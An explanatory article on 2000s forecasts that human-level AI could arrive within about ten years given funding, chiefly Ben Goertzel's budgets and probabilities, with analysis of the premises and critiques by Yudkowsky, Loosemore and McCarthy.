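# Forecasts that human-level AI was ten years away if it were properly funded

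## What is a funding-conditional forecast, and who made them in the 2000s?

A funding-conditional forecast is a claim that something will happen by a certain date if it receives a stated or implied level of funding. In the 2000s, several researchers, including Ben Goertzel, Peter Voss and Itamar Arel, said that a focused team could build human-level artificial intelligence (AI) in about ten years if it had enough money. They belonged to a small movement that called its subject artificial general intelligence (AGI) to distinguish it from what most AI researchers were doing.

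### General and narrow AI

The name comes from the title of a book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). In about 2002 the two editors provisionally called it "Real AI". Goertzel thought that too controversial and asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less.

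In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel use "narrow AI" for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as playing chess, diagnosing illness or proving theorems. They describe an AGI as a program that can solve a variety of complex problems in different domains and that controls itself. It should learn from its surroundings and from teachers, and get better at unfamiliar kinds of problem as it meets more of them. In *Introduction*, a later overview of the field, Wang and Goertzel add the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas.

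Bergmann and Downie (2024) report in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, that there is still no consensus on what would qualify as AGI. They describe it as a hypothetical stage at which a system can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task. The choice of definition matters when someone forecasts a date for AGI. A program that learned broadly, but only as well as a small child, could arguably meet most of Pennachin and Goertzel's requirements but would clearly fail IBM's.

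General intelligence was the original goal of AI. Pennachin and Goertzel write that most researchers dropped it because it had proved so difficult, and that work on it got a bad reputation, like the search for perpetual motion. They thought the comparison unfair because known physics rules out perpetual motion but not a thinking machine.

J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology and AI, puts more of the blame on money. In *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, a fund-raising letter for the Foresight Institute, he recalls that AI grants grew large enough in the 1970s to attract political attention. He says people who were not getting the grants used their political skills against them, and the funding moved from the core of AI to its applications.

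The technical disagreement was over whether solving separate subproblems brings general intelligence closer. Much of mainstream AI assumed that it does. Pennachin and Goertzel agreed only in part, arguing that the best way to build one aspect of a mind by itself is often very different from the best way to build it inside a complete system. Hall's example was the satellite navigation unit, which plans routes and talks. It would have astonished an AI researcher of the 1960s, but it is no help to anyone building the next AI device. If this view is right, waiting for narrow AI to mature gains little, and somebody has to fund general intelligence as a separate project.

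Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had made a similar complaint in a 2000 interview, which Goertzel and Pennachin used to introduce their book. He said the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Goertzel (2007) also attributed the neglect to the difficulty of the research, which he described as harder in practice than narrow AI and harder mathematically than the theory of totally general intelligence. This is in some tension with a ten-year forecast, though the two are compatible if the difficulty is the kind that funded work can overcome.

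By the later 2000s the isolation had eased somewhat. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online survey by the computer scientist Pei Wang, lists several optimistic books and meetings from those years and calls the topic "less taboo (though still far from popular)". Hall relayed Goertzel's report that audiences at mainstream AI meetings no longer laughed him off the stage. An AGI conference series approved by AAAI, the field's main American association, was entering its second year.

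### The people and their projects

Goertzel was the movement's most visible organiser. In the late 1990s he had a company in New York called Webmind, where Pennachin led research and development and Legg also worked. Goertzel and Pennachin then designed the Novamente AI Engine, which took elements from several schools of AI and rebuilt them around one shared way of representing knowledge. They thought the existing techniques differed in too many ways to work if they were simply combined as modules. Goertzel later designed OpenCog, a software framework for AGI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020), the host introduces him as a central figure in the AGI community.

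Voss ran a company called Adaptive AI, whose system was called a2i2. The system combined several learning algorithms for neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain's nerve cells. It was meant to reproduce what such networks do at a fairly high level without copying the biology. The title of his chapter in Goertzel and Pennachin's book includes the phrase "The Direct Path to Artificial General Intelligence".

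Arel worked at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. He, Goertzel, Hall and others wrote a roadmap for the field (Adams, Arel et al., 2011), in which they looked for a practical goal against which to measure progress towards AGI.

Hall is a borderline case. He thought money had gone to the wrong kind of AI, and his letter asked for donations, but he did not make his forecast conditional on funding. He expected "the loop to close in AI sometime in the next decade", meaning that AI would begin to help build further AI.

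### The parts of the forecast

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, accept "if A, then B will happen" as a valid prediction, because anyone who believes it has to change their expectations. One type of prediction they distinguish is the plan, which claims that somebody who carries it out will reach a particular goal. A funding-conditional forecast is a plan in this sense with a deadline.

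A funding-conditional forecast has five elements: the condition, the time allowed, the outcome, the probability, and the start date. Goertzel's 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", shows how much each element can matter. The New Atlantis (2009) described his return to the subject three years later at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI.

The time limit was clearly ten years, on the condition that "we really tried". Goertzel ended the 2009 talk by asking for money and programmers, which suggests what trying involved, but a full condition would also specify the sum, the size of the team and the design it was to build. Without these details, nobody can say when the condition has been met.

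The predicted outcome was the Singularity, which goes beyond AGI. Goertzel, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others use the term for a point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and transforms the world too fast for anyone to foresee the result. A human-level system would normally come earlier, so "ten years to the Singularity" is a bolder forecast than "ten years to AGI".

A forecaster who says that something *could* happen in ten years may think success nearly certain or may give it a one-in-twenty chance. Some of the AGI researchers attached odds to their dates, which makes their forecasts far more informative.

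The forecast does not have a clear starting date. In 2009 Goertzel remarked, perhaps as a joke for the audience, that he had only seven years left, which counts from the day of the first talk and means the forecast expired in 2016. If the ten years begin when the serious effort begins, he still had all ten, because that effort had not begun, and the forecast has no calendar date until somebody pays for it. Nearly two decades after the first talk, the claim appeared in the past tense as a heading, "We could have had AGI by now if we had tried," in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, a post on the writer Calum Chace's website.

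### The contrast with an unconditional date

An unconditional forecast gives a date for an event based on the funding and other conditions the forecaster expects. One example is Kurzweil's forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the Singularity would come in 2045, which he was still being asked to defend many years later in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*. Goertzel explained that he took 2045 as a most likely date, and his own ten years as how fast progress could be with ample funding.

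There is no contradiction in holding both, as a line of probability theory makes clear:

P(AGI in ten years) = P(funded) × P(AGI in ten years, given funding) + P(not funded) × P(AGI in ten years, given no funding)

To use invented numbers, suppose a researcher sees a 50% chance of AGI within ten years if a team is funded, a 1% chance if not, and a 10% chance that anyone will fund one. The overall probability of AGI within ten years is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 6%. The researcher could sincerely tell an investor that ten years might well be enough and tell a journalist that AGI is probably decades away. Someone who heard only the first remark would think the researcher much more optimistic than these numbers warrant.

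Kurzweil's 2045 date is for the Singularity. Armstrong and Sotala quote him as giving 2029 for a computer that passes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. The 2029 date is more comparable to a ten-year forecast of human-level AI, and using it narrows the gap between Kurzweil and the AGI researchers.

Legg, from the same circle as Goertzel, made an unconditional forecast, which named no sum of money and no team. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI. His average was later, 2028, because of the probability he assigned to the 2030s, and he was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036.

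The two kinds of forecast are easy to mix up in a list. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of 95 predictions about the arrival of AI to a single date, and found that dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. Ten years is short by that standard, but listing Goertzel's talk as "2016" would leave out its condition about funding.

### Turing's sixty workers

This kind of forecast is much older than the AGI movement. Turing (1950) estimated how long it would take to write a program that could play the imitation game, the test he introduced in that paper. He doubted that satisfactory play would need more than a billion (10^9) binary digits of storage. Since he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, he reckoned that about sixty workers going steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

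The estimate can be reconstructed with simple arithmetic that is not in Turing's paper. Sixty people writing a thousand digits a day, 365 days a year, produce about 1.1 billion digits in fifty years, close to his figure for storage. The estimate also has most of the elements of a funding-conditional forecast. The condition is a staff of sixty who never waste a day's work, the outcome is good play at the imitation game, and Turing says "might" instead of giving a probability. The fifty years run to the end of the century, when he expected people to be able to try the experiment. He asked for labour where the later forecasters asked for money, but labour can be priced in wages.

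Turing did not recommend the plan. He wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain has so little built-in mechanism that people could program it easily. Goertzel and Arel later set similar goals, aiming for a machine with roughly a small child's abilities before an adult one. Turing warned that nobody could expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. One would have to build a machine, see how well it learned, and try another. He did not estimate how many people this would take or when it would succeed.

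### Compute, ideas and focus

Any claim that money would bring human-level AI closer depends on a view about the bottleneck, the input whose shortage most limits progress. One candidate is compute, the speed and memory of the available machines. Another is ideas, since perhaps nobody yet knows what to build. The third is focus, a dedicated team working full time for years on one design for general intelligence. Money can buy focus fairly directly, because it pays salaries, and it can buy compute up to the limit of what the hardware of the day can do. It is much less clear whether funding can lead to new ideas on a schedule.

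Turing wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He expected engineering to advance far enough, and he thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already. The AGI researchers of the 2000s agreed more with him than with colleagues who thought the basic insights were still missing. They believed that the ideas and the computers were largely in place and that they lacked a funded team.

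The point about ideas needs an argument because Pennachin and Goertzel's own history of the field describes two organised efforts that they fault for their ideas. Doug Lenat began Cyc in the mid-1980s to give a machine common sense by writing out everyday knowledge in formal logic. It had a large and highly trained staff, but Pennachin and Goertzel judge that it drifted away from general intelligence and that the kind of knowledge it collected was only a small part of what a mind needs. Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to put all the pieces together, and they say it failed because it lacked an underlying theory of mind.

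A ten-year forecast therefore also requires that somebody already has a design good enough to build. Pennachin and Goertzel gave their own approach "an excellent chance" of reaching AGI, but in the same passage they conceded that researchers' intuitions about their own projects are "highly chancy". They also conceded that the designs in the book contradict one another so much that a good percentage of the contributors must be significantly wrong. Anyone who wanted to fund focused work would first have had to choose one of those designs.

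## How much money, how many people and how many years did they ask for?

Goertzel and Arel mentioned sums from $1.5 million a year to trillions of dollars. The results they expected ranged from a machine with the abilities of a small child to the Singularity. Most of the record comes from Goertzel, who answered the question repeatedly in talks, interviews and online posts. Arel gave one sum and Voss gave none. The last column of the table gives the speaker's confidence as a percentage if he stated one, and otherwise gives any wording that indicates how confident he was.

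| Date | Speaker | Condition | Time | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Goertzel | "If we really tried"; no sum | 10 years | Positive Singularity | None given |
| 2006 or early 2007 | Goertzel | Concerted funding of the field; no sum | By 2020 | Powerful AGI | "Could quite possibly" |
| 2006 or early 2007 | Goertzel | Enough funding for Novamente, and everything goes right | 5 years | Powerful AGI | "Could" |
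| October 2007 | Goertzel | A concerted focus, starting at once; no sum | By 2015; by 2020 | Singularity | "Not an absurdity"; "patently achievable" |
| 2008 | Goertzel | Unlimited money | 5 years | Human-level AGI | "Wouldn't be surprised" |
| 2008 | Goertzel | Limited funding | 20 years | Human-level AGI | "Might" |
| 2008 | Goertzel | Adequate funding: $10M a year ample, $1.5M a year perhaps enough | 3 to 10 years | Human-level AGI | "Reasonably likely" |
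| June 2009 | Goertzel | $3M a year | 10 years | AGI | 80% |
| June 2009 | Goertzel | Funding stays at its current level | 20 years; 30 years | AGI | 70%; 98% |
| October 2009 | Arel | About $10M | 3 to 5 years; 10 years | "Baby" AI; human-level AI | "Possible" |
| Late 2000s | Voss | Sufficient funding; no sum | Within 10 years | Human-level AI | None given |
| After 2008 | Goertzel, retelling the 2006 talk | Trillions of dollars | 10 years | Positive Singularity | None given |
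| October 2010 | Goertzel | 33 people, $5M a year, $25M in all | 5 years | AGI toddler | "My bet" |

### The dates

Goertzel probably gave his talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" in 2006, although a later essay of his dates it to 2007. The New Atlantis reports that he said on stage in 2009 that the year was 2006. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* also lists a 2007 talk by him called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try", so he presumably gave the ten-year talk the year before.

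Goertzel kept the 2016 deadline in these talks, but elsewhere he gave later dates with less demanding conditions. In a talk he published early in 2007, he proposed 2020 for "powerful AGI", provided that somebody made a concerted effort to fund the field. A Singularity in 2016 would require AGI by then, so the two dates are consistent only if "really trying" meant much more than concerted funding. He may not have meant either date very exactly. He told the audience that he was taking the number "not quite out of a hat" and that 2020 had "a nice ring to it". He also warned that it is much easier to predict what will happen than when, and gave the example of Microsoft, which could not say how long the next version of Windows would take.

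The 2020 date depended on researchers taking ideas about the mind from cognitive science and implementing them with ordinary algorithms. Goertzel thought that learning how the brain works and emulating it would take until about 2040. He admitted that the faster route was riskier, because the designs might fail. For his own Novamente project he suggested five years, "if we got enough funding and everything went right". Funding can't guarantee that everything goes right, so this forecast is closer to a best case than to an estimate.

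In October 2007, Goertzel told Norm Nason, in an interview for the website Machines Like Us, that a Singularity by 2015 was "not an absurdity" and one by 2020 was "patently achievable" if a concerted focus began at once. These dates rested on a guess about how fast the system would learn. He planned to put it into online virtual worlds, where potentially millions of people could teach it, and his gut feeling was that it would learn faster than a human child. But he said the speed would depend partly on how many of those people had a reason to teach it the right things, so his forecast relied on them as well as on paid staff.

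He tied the date to money more directly the following spring, just after the first AGI conference. According to the notes for an interview that BlogTalkRadio (2017) later carried, he would not be surprised to see human-level AGI in five years with unlimited money, but it might take twenty with limited funding. The notes praise him for making no absolute predictions.

### From trillions of dollars to a dozen salaries

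When Goertzel retold his 2006 talk after 2008, he spoke of trillions of dollars. A single trillion is ten thousand times the largest budget he ever proposed for a laboratory. A forecast that depends on that much money is about what a whole society could do if it reordered its spending, and an individual investor could not act on it.

In a 2008 comment on a blog post called "Dreams of AI Design", Ben Goertzel wrote that it was "reasonably likely" that OpenCogPrime, a design for AGI to be built on his OpenCog framework, could lead to human-level AGI in three to ten years. As far as he could recall, he had always made such projections conditional on adequate funding. He did not think the work would take a Manhattan Project. He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample, and that the team might manage on $1.5 million a year with care and not too much bad luck.

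Goertzel's $10 million a year was what he thought it would take to verify or refute, with reasonable certainty, his hypothesis that the design was adequate, and not strictly the price of human-level AGI. A funder could have spent $100 million and learned that the design was inadequate. The smaller sum might bring "amazing results within as little as 3 years", which is too vague to count as an outcome. He also thought that volunteers might reach the goal with no funding at all, though he called this a particularly difficult path. He would have considered the work roughly as worthwhile if it took five times as long as he estimated, or fifteen to fifty years instead of three to ten.

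When Sander Olson interviewed him in June 2009, Goertzel saw an 80% chance of a "sentient" AI within ten years with proper funding, and $3 million a year would be adequate, according to a summary of the interview reproduced in a reader's comment on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel. Ten years at that rate would cost $30 million. Strictly, a sentient machine is one that has experiences, regardless of how well it solves problems. But the summary later uses just the term AGI, so the 80% probably refers to that.

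Goertzel later budgeted $130,000 a year for each employee, including overheads. At that rate, $1.5 million pays for eleven or twelve people, $3 million for 23 and $10 million for 77. This conversion is not his, and it leaves no money for computers. In the talk published in 2007, he said Novamente had three people working on it full time. The smallest of these budgets would therefore have increased the full-time staff from three to about a dozen, and the largest would have paid for no more than a medium-sized software company.

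In October 2009 Arel gave a similar figure of about $10 million, with a "baby" AI in three to five years and human-level AI in ten. That is $1 million a year if the money had to last the whole decade, or between $2 million and $3.3 million a year if it was all for the baby AI.

Arel was less specific at the Singularity Summit that month. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he asked who in the audience expected AGI within ten years, and was surprised that only about a fifth raised their hands. When somebody asked how many resources the goal deserved, he answered "lots". The reporter heard no evidence that AGI was just around the corner. Jata (2009), who was also in the audience, was more sympathetic to the research but noted in *Singularity Summit* that Arel was "awfully vague about results, saying only that AGI is 'possible within 10 years.'"

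Voss was no more specific, since his only condition for human-level AI within a decade was sufficient funding.

### The 2010 budget

Goertzel published his most complete request in October 2010. He and his colleagues had just finished a 900-page book on the design, which he now called CogPrime. Enthusiasts often asked him whether fast progress would take an "AGI Manhattan Project" or something smaller, and he replied by describing the smallest team he thought could make reasonably fast progress.

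Ten people would work on the AI itself, most of them excellent programmers who also understood the theory. Five more would get the software running efficiently on a network of machines, five would work on robots, and five would develop a virtual world for the system to act in. A system administrator, two software testers, a project manager and a "Minister of Information" to keep the documentation in order brought the total to 30, and Goertzel, Pennachin and a business manager made it 33. Fewer than a third of the staff would have worked on the AI directly, which fits Goertzel's belief that he already had the design and needed people to build it.

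The payroll came to $4.3 million a year. Goertzel rounded this up to $5 million to cover hardware and an office, and assumed five years, for a total of $25 million. He described both the robotics and virtual-world groups as optional, but the total includes both. Leaving one out would have saved $3.25 million in salaries over five years.

Location mattered more. He thought the same project might cost $35 million in Silicon Valley and $13 million in a cheaper country such as Brazil or China, or $10 million if it relied more on staff from outside the United States. He did not want to staff it with programmers fresh out of college. In a reply to a reader, he said that for rapid success at least half the team should already have worked on OpenCog or Novamente. The limited number of such people would have restricted what a larger budget could do.

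He was willing to bet that the $25 million would produce an AGI toddler, in either a virtual world or a robot. He thought this might take as little as three years or as much as seven or eight, which at $5 million a year would cost between $15 million and $40 million. Even if he lost the bet, he was sure that the team would make enough progress in five years to convince funders to continue. The money was thus a first instalment on human-level AI, and he gave no price for the rest, though he told the same reader that getting from a toddler to something like a Nobel-winning scientist might not take much longer.

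Goertzel wrote that his answer had hardly changed in five years. That is true of the annual cost, since from 2008 on his figures for a dedicated team stayed between $1.5 million and $10 million a year. But his estimate of what the money would achieve changed a good deal. In 2009 he gave an 80% chance of AGI for a total of $30 million, and sixteen months later he estimated that $25 million would pay for the AI toddler. He may have become more cautious, or thought a toddler would be a more believable pitch.

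His estimate of how much of the system already existed also stayed the same. In the talk published in 2007, he said the Novamente software was maybe 40% complete. In 2010 he estimated that his teams had implemented maybe 40% of CogPrime, a close relative of the Novamente design. He cautioned that the figure depended on how one measured it, and said that commercial projects had largely determined which parts got built. The estimate could have stayed the same because progress was slow without proper funding, as he complained. It could also have stayed the same because the design kept growing as the programmers worked on it, in which case five years for the remainder looks optimistic.

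He had no funder for this budget. He had spoken to people rich enough to pay for it, and many were interested, but they wanted more confidence that the project would succeed. He concluded that, barring some luck, he would need a spectacular demonstration, an "AGI Sputnik", to convince them. He recognised that it would be hard to produce one without the money.

### How much difference would the money have made?

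To tell how much of the 80% chance comes from the funding, we also need the chance of AGI over the same ten years without it. In the 2009 interview, Goertzel put the probability of AGI at current funding at 70% within twenty years and 98% within thirty, but he gave no ten-year figure. The calculations below, which are not his, estimate one from those two figures, and the result depends heavily on how we assume the probability grows over time.

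The simplest assumption is that every year brings the same chance of success, p, if nobody has succeeded before. The probability of success by year t is then

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^t

If the chance of success, p, is the same each year, Goertzel's 70% for twenty years means that (1 − p)^20 = 0.30, so p is about 5.8%. The probability of ten years without success is the square root of 0.30, or about 0.55, which leaves about a 45% chance of success within ten years. On this assumption, generous funding raises the ten-year chance from 45% to 80%.

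This does not fit his other figure. A constant 5.8% a year gives only 84% by year thirty, and he said 98%. To match both figures, the yearly chance has to rise. That is plausible for a project whose early years go into building parts that do little until most of them are in place. A Weibull curve, which engineers often use to model how long components last before they fail, allows for a rising chance:

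P(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the timescale and k the shape. The yearly chance is constant if k equals 1 and rises if k is greater than 1. There are two unknowns and Goertzel gave two probabilities, which is enough to fix the curve:

(20/λ)^k = −ln 0.30 ≈ 1.204

(30/λ)^k = −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.912

Dividing the second equation by the first gives 1.5^k ≈ 3.25, so k is about 2.9 and λ is about 18.8 years. The curve therefore gives about a 15% chance of success within ten years. If success has not come earlier, the chance of it is close to zero in the first year, about 4% in the tenth and about 15% in the twentieth. On this curve, funding raises the ten-year chance from 15% to 80%, making success more than five times as likely, compared with less than twice as likely in the constant-chance version.

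The Weibull estimate deserves more weight because it fits both of his answers, but many other curves fit them too. His answers imply only that the ten-year chance without new money is at most 70%, so funding could add as little as ten percentage points.

The effect is easier to estimate in years. At current funding, his figures reach 70% in year twenty and 98% in year thirty, so they must pass 80% between those years. With $3 million a year, they reach 80% in year ten. The money therefore saves between ten and twenty years, or about twelve according to the Weibull curve. This is consistent with the 2008 radio interview, in which limited funding took fifteen years longer than unlimited funding. If Goertzel was right, each year saved would have cost between $1.5 million and $3 million, which helps explain his frustration that nobody would pay.

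However, he was 98% confident of AGI by 2039 even if funding stayed where it was. A sceptic who thought human-level AI was centuries away would have rejected that forecast as firmly as the ten-year one, and would have had little reason to care about the price.

The interview's summary gives Goertzel's confidence without the extra funding as 80%, but his own answer gives 70% for twenty years. His answer is more reliable, and whoever wrote the summary may have carried the 80% over from the funded case. Using 80% for twenty years would raise the ten-year chance without new money to 55% under a constant yearly chance and to about 30% on the Weibull curve. The Weibull figure is twice the earlier estimate and would reduce the gain from funding from 65 percentage points to 50.

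## Why did they think focus was missing, and not ideas?

Goertzel could put a price on human-level AI because he thought most of the remaining work was construction. Arel and Voss took much the same view. None of them laid the reasoning out step by step, but what they and Hall wrote adds up to an argument with five premises:

1. Almost nobody works on general intelligence, because the money in AI goes to narrow AI. Hall made this case in his fund-raising letter.
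2. A workable design exists. Goertzel wrote in October 2010 that he sincerely believed he had "a recipe for creating a human-level thinking machine".
3. The parts of the design either work already or pose research problems that good people can solve. Goertzel counted several problems in CogPrime that were each the size of a doctoral thesis, and trusted his intuition that they were tractable.
4. What remains is integration, which is engineering. In the same 2010 post, Goertzel held that if all the parts worked "vaguely as expected", the whole should lead to human-level AGI.
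5. A small team working full time on one design does this kind of work best. Goertzel's budget for 33 people is the fullest statement of this premise.

If all five are true, whoever funds the team can expect human-level AI. The argument also requires fast enough computers, which Goertzel believed he had. None of this shows that the work would take ten years. Goertzel admitted in 2008 that he had no rigorous calculation behind his time estimate, and he thought it was more important to know what needed doing than how long it would take.

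### CogPrime and Arel's design

CogPrime depends on what Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, calls cognitive synergy, in which several processes control one system and each helps the others when they would get stuck alone. Goertzel links these processes to different kinds of memory: declarative (facts), procedural (skills), sensory and episodic (perceptions and past events), attentional (what deserves thought at the moment) and intentional (goals).

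Each kind has its own way of learning. A system of probabilistic logic draws conclusions from facts. An evolutionary method finds procedures by generating small programs, testing them and varying the best ones. Attention works like an economy, in which pieces of knowledge compete for a limited currency of importance. All these processes read from and write to the same network of nodes and links, so each can immediately use the others' results.

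The methods are combined because each one alone faces a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. As a made-up example, a reasoner that can draw any of 20 conclusions at each step has about 10 trillion ten-step chains to consider. If the attention process can narrow the 20 to the three most promising, about 59,000 chains remain. The reasoner can also help the evolutionary method, which may have thousands of candidate programs to test, by using past experience to guess which ones are worth testing.

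Goertzel's book on the design ended by describing how a robot or virtual character running CogPrime would respond to the request "Build me something surprising out of blocks." It would have to know some facts about blocks and about what surprises people, have some skill at stacking, and remember what it had built before so that it didn't build the same thing again. A program that did only one of these things well would fail. So integration, to Goertzel, meant designing the parts so that each could use the others' unfinished work, which is much more than connecting one finished program's output to the next one's input.

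Arel's design had only two main parts. The first inferred the current situation from raw sensory data using deep learning, in which each layer of a network finds patterns in the output of the layer below. The second chose what to do in that situation using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to rewards. The action changed the world, new data came in, and the cycle repeated.

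Two parts are easier to join than five or six, and here only a description of the situation has to pass between them. But they still depend on each other. A robot's camera takes in far more than the robot needs, and the perceptual part should keep only what matters for action, which the other part is still learning.

### Narrow AI as competitor and supplier

The first premise is mostly right as a description of the field. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review of the field's history for a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. He quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who, like Pennachin and Goertzel, thought the field turned away from general systems partly because such systems were hard to build. If they were right, more money might not have brought researchers back.

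The argument for a separate project also depends on narrow AI contributing little to general intelligence, which is more doubtful. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects that the term AGI divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those supposedly wasting their time. She points out that some "narrow" goals, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

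Goertzel himself relied on narrow AI. In 2010 he argued that CogPrime's parts would probably work, citing the theory and practice of computer science and narrow AI as evidence. In an article on the website of IIIM, the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, he credited the AI field with many ingenious algorithms. A sceptical funder could have answered that narrow AI funding was already paying to develop his components.

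According to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), he still expected narrow AI to reach a limit. He thought progress in deep neural networks would stall fairly soon and that this would set off the AGI revolution. Six years later, the most capable general systems were still deep neural networks.

### From working parts to a working whole

Goertzel thought each part of CogPrime was "very likely" to work roughly as expected, but the whole design could still be unlikely to work. If a design has ten essential parts, each with an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To reach the 80% chance of AGI that Goertzel gave in 2009, each part would need a chance of about 98%, even if ten working parts were certain to make a mind. This calculation is not Goertzel's, and it is a little harsh because a funded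 team could replace a part that failed, though that would take time and he had promised a date.

The larger difficulty is that the evidence that the parts worked came from using them separately. In his article for IIIM, Goertzel called making them work together "a tall order", because separate research communities had developed them for different tasks. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) reports that fitting an AI process tightly into OpenCog tended to take more work than preparing a similar one for use by itself. So CogPrime needed somewhat different versions of the parts from those that had been shown to work.

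Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked this kind of confidence in his 2008 post "Dreams of AI Design". He was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, which also paid for some of the OpenCog work. He argued that AI consists of reducing the mental to the non-mental, and that having a mind doesn't teach anyone how to do this. A designer can label a component with a mental word and then predict what it will do by imagining a person doing it. The prediction feels like understanding, but it comes from the designer's own brain, which the machine won't have. Saying that the mental quality will "emerge" from many simple parts doesn't explain how it will.

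CogPrime's reasoning and learning methods were real algorithms that ran on computers, so it was more than a set of labels. The objection is stronger against the claim that the whole system would be intelligent. In the IIIM article, Goertzel says that intelligence depends on certain structures emerging across all of a system's knowledge. He conjectures that the right integration will produce these structures, but he does not derive them from the algorithms.

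Goertzel replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that he had no mathematical proof the design would work for human-level AGI. He said his estimate was his best judgement after discussing the issues with many knowledgeable people, and that it could be a mistake but not "a naive or stupid mistake".

It would be unreasonable to demand proof before funding research, and Goertzel's judgement was worth something because he had worked on these systems for years. But if nobody knows whether the parts will add up to a mind, putting them together is an experiment. It could deserve $25 million and still fail, so a good argument for funding it is not necessarily a good reason to believe it will succeed in ten years.

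Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, raised a related problem in a comment on Goertzel and Wigmore's post. Programmers usually improve a system in small steps, which works only if a slightly different design can produce slightly better behaviour. Loosemore expected that slightly better behaviour would often require a completely different design. A team would then keep adjusting parameters, making no progress and having no idea why. Loosemore planned to stay as close as possible to the human design, because evolution had presumably found a range of designs in which small changes help.

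Goertzel agreed that this sort of trouble existed even inside most of OpenCog's modules. He thought careful and creative analysis could still find designs that worked, which the team would then have to tune by experiment. Neither man had data to settle the matter. But if Loosemore was right, a well-funded team could have had every component running and still been an unknown number of years from the goal.

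Later papers suggest it was still an open question whether ideas were missing. *From here to AGI* (Goertzel and Yu, 2014) described the complex architectures aimed at AGI as still "partially implemented and inadequately tested", but projected that its roadmap might take a decade or less. In 2017 Goertzel presented a formal model of cognitive synergy, which he hoped was a step towards proving theorems about how synergy relates to general intelligence. He had been working on the design for about twenty years by then and still lacked a theory of how its parts would produce general intelligence.

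### Why a small team?

Goertzel's account of integration gives a good reason to want a dedicated team. If algorithms from separate research communities fit together badly, somebody has to design them together, and a department where each researcher works on a different method is unlikely to do that. The work would also take years to produce results, so it suits salaried programmers better than students who need to finish a thesis.

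A single team also doesn't need the whole field to agree. Adams and colleagues began their roadmap with no well-defined starting point and no agreed target, according to a passage quoted in *Measuring the Progress of AI* (Adjodah and Hadley, 2015). A company can simply choose a design, but everything then depends on that choice.

But the same account can support a different policy. In the IIIM article, Goertzel concludes that everyone working on AGI should cooperate more closely, learn each other's theories and build on common frameworks. That might mean funding meetings, shared software and visiting researchers before funding a single laboratory.

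Goertzel had already worked with a large full-time staff at Webmind, which had a 45-person AGI research team between 1998 and 2001. That was more than the 33 people he asked for in 2010. He said the experience had taught him a good deal about what not to do, and a second team could have benefited from those lessons.

### McCarthy's Einsteins

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that ideas were missing. In a 1977 article, he said that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, and that you want "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with "the Einsteins first". He believed it would take five to 500 years. Muehlhauser could find no earlier version of this remark, McCarthy's best known on the subject.

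People often repeat the remark in a longer form. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates it to 1978 and has McCarthy asking for 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. This version leaves out the order in which the physicists and the project are needed. The order matters for the argument about funding because a large project is useful after the breakthrough, and McCarthy gave no reason to think it would produce one.

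McCarthy was also serious about the wide range of dates. He had already estimated five to five hundred years at the end of 1972, when he was arguing for continued military funding of AI research. The range was so wide because, in his view, researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems. He thought at least one stroke of genius was necessary, after which human-level intelligence might take only a few years or might require many more discoveries. He still wanted the money, arguing that AI was a long-term science like physics or chemistry.

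In *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft encyclopedia article, McCarthy (1978) was more specific about what was missing. He wrote that existing programs had no general view of the world or of actions and events, and that human-level intelligence outside narrow domains was far off until somebody made a breakthrough there. He expected researchers to work on subproblems separately and then combine the solutions, the method that Pennachin and Goertzel later distrusted. He thought one of the pieces did not exist yet, but he did not object to integration as such.

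By 1984 he had not decided how far off human-level AI was. In *The State of the Art*, Johnson (1984) reports him saying that brilliance might be enough to solve AI, "so that all we lack is one Einstein". But he thought AI was more likely to be a difficult science like genetics, which took about a century to get from Mendel's pea experiments to the structure of DNA.

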